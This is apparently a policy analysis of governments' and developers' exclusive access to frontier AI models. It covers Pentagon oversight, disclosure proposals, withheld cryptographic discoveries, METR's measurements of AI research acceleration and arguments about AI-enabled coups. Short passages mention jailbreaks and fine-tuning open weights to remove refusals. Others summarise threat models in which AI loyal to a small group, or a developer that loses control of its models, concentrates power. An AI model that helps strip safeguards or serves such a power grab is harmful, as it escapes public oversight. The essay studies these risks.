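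The speed of the campaign makes the question more pressing. Central Command hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, and reportedly 13,000 by April 6. Many people can review targets at once, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each. But Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, warned that human approval could become a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who created Project Maven, worried that a military making more decisions might not be making the right ones. A developer's usage policy can require a human to make the decision, but judging whether that person had enough time requires access to the operation's records.

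OpenAI says its arrangement, with company-run filters and cleared staff, will let it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects its red lines. This is better than a deployment in which the developer sees nothing, but a filter checks only what goes into and comes out of the model. It can't show whether an answer is later used in a spreadsheet or a strike order, and it may not be able to detect whether a file about an American came from a court-approved search or a data broker. OpenAI's cleared engineers may learn more, but secrecy law would stop them from telling most of their colleagues, including executives without clearances.

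### How could the public learn more without exposing secrets?

Jessica Tillipman, who studies procurement law, argues in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) that contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI. She doubts that this "regulation by contract" suits matters like surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also makes the rules harder for outsiders to find out, because contracts, unlike laws passed by Congress, don't have to be published. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, wants rules and oversight at every stage of a military AI program, from purchase to deployment.

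The easiest improvement to the spending data would be for Congress to add other transaction agreements to the awards that agencies must report to USAspending, as Arkin's office has suggested. The Pentagon already reports these agreements to SAM.gov, where a foreign intelligence service could presumably open an account, so the usual objection that detailed spending figures let an adversary map the Pentagon's priorities is weak here. Agencies could keep truly secret programs out of both databases.

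Governments or developers could also disclose that a restricted model exists. A short public entry might give its name, its first date of use, the public model it came from, and whether it has extra training, fewer refusals or both. Officials could object that even this would tell rivals where the United States is investing. That is a good objection for a model trained on one region's dialects, since the skill would point to a target, but it is less convincing for a general-purpose model. Anthropic advertised Claude Gov, including its language skills, and the Pentagon published the accuracy of both GPS signals for years. An entry could leave out the model's specialty, or appear a year late, and still let outsiders measure its users' head start over the public.

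Regular reports to Congress could go further. Each year, agencies could give the armed services and intelligence committees a list of the models in classified use, the limits in each contract, and any breaches or serious errors. Agencies already share secrets with these committees, so the main objection is that members disclose them. Warner's remark about Mythos supports this objection, since he described a classified test at a public hearing, but it is also one of the few reasons the public knows about the test. Another problem is that members who keep the secret can't explain their concerns to voters, though including a short unclassified summary in each report would help.

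Inspectors with security clearances could find out the most. They could give the public and government versions of a model the same tasks and compare the results, read a sample of prompts, and check how long officers took to review the model's suggestions before acting. Inspectors general and GAO already have staff who audit secret programs, though few of them may know how to test a frontier model. Agencies would object that prompt logs reveal targets and sources, and that every extra reader could leak them. A small permanent team working only on the agency's own network would limit that risk.

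The harder problem with audits is credibility, because the public would see the conclusion but not the evidence. The inspectors would have to be independent of both the office that uses the model and the company that sells it. They could publish a few facts that don't reveal any operation, such as the number of contract breaches they found. They would also need permission to tell the supplier about breaches, since it might otherwise never learn of them.

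## Do these arrangements create capability that the public never gets?

Outsiders can't test government models, but public releases and disclosures show which advantages have ended and which could last. Selected clients have so far lost their lead in general ability within months, when the public got a comparable model. The advantages that may stay reserved for longer are fewer refusals, training on secret data, very large computing budgets, and discoveries made during a head start. In the clearest example of a reserved discovery, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, reported them to the US government, and kept the details from everyone else.

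### What catches up and what may not

| Advantage | What would end it | How long it may last |
|---|---|---|
| Greater general ability | A public model that is as good | Weeks to months so far |
| Fewer refusals | Looser safeguards, wider vetting, a jailbreak or an equally skilled open model | As long as developers think the answers are too dangerous to sell |
| Training on secret data | Declassification, or public data that teaches the same thing | Possibly decades, for narrow skills |
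| A very large computing budget | Cheaper computing, or a rival with as much money | As long as the budget does |
| A discovery made with the model | Publication, a repair or an independent discovery | Days for a flaw that someone fixes, years for a secret that stays useful |

Developers earn money by selling general capability, so they have a strong reason to release it. The first Glasswing partners' lead in general work lasted 63 days, and vetted clients got version 5.2 on the same day as the public. Government users waiting for security approval have often been behind the public.

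A later public release does less to end an advantage that comes from fewer refusals, because a stronger public model usually has safeguards on its most dangerous skills. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity. It planned to release the model broadly but give its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Skills that only vetted clients can use this year may be ordinary next year, when developers will be withholding more dangerous ones. Any one skill probably stays reserved until an open model has it, because anyone with the model's weights can fine-tune it to stop refusing.

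Training on classified files could in principle give the longest-lasting advantage, though there is no public evidence that it has begun. The advantage would be narrow. Knowledge of how one country's radar behaves, for example, helps with little else and loses value when that country changes its equipment.

The effect of computing budgets is harder to see. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a post by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thinks AI companies run their own models with roughly 10,000 times more computing than the public does. That number is a rough guess. Extra computing can matter a great deal when a correct answer is easy to recognize. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of finding a certain flaw on each independent attempt. With the same weights, a user who can afford 10 attempts has about a 1% chance of finding it, while a client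 who can afford 1,000 has about a 63% chance.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on December 5 that, in the preceding months, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so users have to replace the affected methods, which takes longer than patching a program. The companies wrote that the US government's new post-quantum standards, designed to withstand future quantum computers, use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. They saw no immediate threat to the public.

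Both companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The public first heard about the findings from officials. On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards.

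The companies are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Without those dates, outsiders cannot work out how long the government's head start was.

The models that found the weaknesses may eventually go on sale, but buyers are unlikely to get the discoveries with them. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening safeguards so that their commercial and internal models won't help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A customer who asked the same underlying model for such an attack would therefore probably get a refusal.

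The government gained at least an early warning and more time to protect its own networks. If the attacks are practical, or become so, the NSA could also use them to read foreign communications. Switching to new standards would not protect messages already recorded. There is no public evidence that anyone has used the weaknesses this way, and the companies' assurance about the immediate threat suggests that doing so would at least be difficult.

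The weaknesses may not stay secret, because two companies found such weaknesses independently and a third could do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that others besides American labs are doing this research. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. Organizations that take longer will stay vulnerable to anyone else who finds the weaknesses.

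Developers have published less dangerous results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on November 30 the company announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum standards, and that independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical.

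Publishing harmless results and withholding dangerous ones is sensible, and it gives defenders time. But it also means the public record of AI discoveries will tend to omit the most consequential findings.

### Developers are their own first customers

A developer's own staff can use a new model before any client gets it. Both companies made the cryptographic discoveries with unreleased models, which shows that this early use can be valuable.

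The most detailed outside study of the subject is by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the best measurement, an index that combines many tests, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration came from AI.

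Unreleased models affect that estimate. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and otherwise the same pace of progress as before. Including the internal models makes a lasting acceleration seem more likely.

It is harder to tell how far ahead the internal models are. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, estimated from METR's chart that two internal versions differed by about three weeks of progress from public models with the same dates. This is one anonymous commenter's reading of a graph and depends on a guess about which models are related. The America First Policy Institute estimated a gap of about two months for early 2026. The gap presumably grows while a model is in testing and shrinks when it goes on sale.

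A bank with early access to a model may find flaws in its software sooner, but only the developer can use the model to help build the next one. If that makes the developer's research faster than its competitors', its lead could grow with each generation. Competitors can do the same with their own models, however, so faster research doesn't necessarily put one company further ahead.

METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a legitimate commercial reason, but the redactions prevent readers from checking the main conclusion.

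Anthropic also gave the public a slightly more reassuring account than its private one. In August it reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, in which the company's central estimate was just below two but it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The numbers hardly differ, but the public version left out how close the company thought it might be to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

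### What is a head start worth?

One way to put a number on a head start is to ask how much harder a task the client's model can do. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. If that length doubles at a steady rate, then:

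gain = 2^(head start ÷ doubling time)

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's widely shared chart showed the length of tasks AI models can complete doubling every four months, or about 120 days, and that METR's November 2026 update found some abilities still growing exponentially. At that rate, a 63-day lead is 0.525 of a doubling, so the client's model can complete tasks about 1.4 times as long (2^0.525). If the public's best model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 10 hours, the client's model would succeed half the time on tasks that take about 14 hours.

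| Head start | Example | Gain in task length |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days | Selected companies' use of GPT-5.6 | 1.1 times |
| 30 days | The longest government review under the June order | 1.2 times |
| 63 days | Mythos-class model for general work | 1.4 times |
| 136 days | Mythos-class scans of a company's own code | 2.2 times |
| 182 days | Direct use of Mythos for defensive security | 2.9 times |

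The last two rows assume that security skills improve at the same rate as the rest.

Uncertainty about METR's method makes little difference to these results. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by at most 10%. With a doubling time of 108 or 132 days, the 63-day lead still corresponds to a factor of 1.4 to 1.5. The time horizons themselves are less certain, but the formula uses only their growth rate.

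A change in the pace of progress would matter more. If the doubling time fell to 60 days, the same 63-day lead would be worth a factor of about 2.1. The doubling time could also be longer for ordinary work than for METR's tests, and at 240 days the lead would be worth a factor of only about 1.2. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's measure with companies' internal data on real research tasks, using the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure was growing much more slowly than the extrapolations.

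The calculation also infers the size of the lead from the length of the head start, which works only if progress is smooth. Mythos Preview was a jump in capability, about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking tests by Epoch AI's estimate. Using seven months in the formula gives a factor of about 3.4, so the first clients' lead in hacking may have been much larger than the calculated factor of 1.4 during the 63 days it lasted.

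Equal multiples do not always represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI models, that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Models are also hard to test on very long tasks. METR warned in 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Later that year, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

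Being able to complete longer tasks doesn't translate directly into more useful work. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment that measured usefulness more directly. METR randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. METR had published results for Opus 4.6 at least 109 days before Fable 5 came out, and the formula gives a factor of 1.9 for that interval. But the pilot used a single task and measured speed instead of task length, so the close match may be a coincidence.

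Finally, the formula measures how far ahead a client is on a given day, but not how the client uses that time. A client that finds a dangerous flaw on its third day with a model keeps that knowledge after the public catches up, while another might spend all 63 days waiting for legal approval to use the software.

### Could a few people turn a lead into power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a small group seize control of a country. In the past, a coup needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and enough of them could stop it by refusing. AI that did their work would weaken that check, especially if it was loyal to a particular leader or had loyalties that its developer had hidden. The group might also have exclusive access to AI that is better at hacking, weapons design or strategic planning. They want developers and governments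 to share powerful capabilities among several parties that can check one another, and to build AI that refuses to help with a coup.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI developer that automates its own research could become much more capable without outsiders noticing, because it would not have to release a product or hire thousands of people. The developer might lose control of its models, or gain enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions. They recommend rules for the internal use of models and more disclosure to governments.

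In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect a slower process. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting that product widely adopted, which can take decades because organizations have to change how they work. In their view, having a better model is very different from having the power to control events. They also oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, partly because that would concentrate power. They and Davidson's group both see danger in exclusive access, but disagree about how quickly it could become decisive.

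Other reasons to expect leads to shrink are that developers need revenue, rivals copy successful ideas, and large agencies are slow to adopt anything new.

The arguments became more urgent in November 2026, after METR's study of Anthropic. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, thought a simple extrapolation implied that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives its own development, was less than a year away. He also wanted Congress to demand the unredacted report. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Kapoor responded later that month to METR's new tests of judgment. Newsroom America reported that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that he called for much more work to understand their abilities.

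### Which premises does the record support?

The premise that AI could replace the people whose cooperation a coup requires has the least support so far. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organization's standard for an employee. In one of METR's tests, models designed new ways to evaluate AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. A soldier's or official's job also involves judgment and dealing with other people. These results date from late 2026 and could change quickly, but they suggest that today's systems could not run a ministry or an army.

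Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption fits most government offices well. Security approval took months, and CISA was among the last to get Mythos. Their account fits small expert teams less well. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos before the public could buy a comparable model, and a few researchers at two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses. Computers can also often check the answers in hacking and mathematics, and current models are strongest at work that can be checked this way. A team doing this work can benefit from a short lead without first reorganizing a large bureaucracy.

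The evidence supports the premise that AI speeds up AI research, but not that one developer is pulling away from the rest. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR said this could be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Rivals have also stayed close, even in hacking, where GPT-5.5 was only a few months behind Mythos Preview.

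Stix and colleagues' concern about secrecy has more support, given Anthropic's private estimate and its redactions. But the company invited METR in and let it publish its overall conclusion and disclose that the redactions mattered.

The pursuit of revenue has pushed developers to release general capabilities quickly, as the commercial argument predicts, but it has done less to make dangerous capabilities available. In September, Axios described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to convince investors that they were growing while assuring governments that their models were safe. A company in that position has reason to sell a strong model widely but restrict the capabilities that could cause a scandal.

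Competition among developers also does little to limit the government's power, because the government can replace a supplier that refuses, as the Pentagon has largely done with Anthropic. Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals, yet both reported their cryptographic discoveries to the same government and consulted it about what to tell the public. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called such cooperation "essential" to national security, Caputo and colleagues reported. It may well be essential when the discovery is a flaw in the world's encryption. But if officials wanted to use AI against their political opponents, a single company's refusal would be less likely to stop them if they had several suppliers. Congress, the courts and inspectors would have to restrain them, and would first need to know what the government could do.
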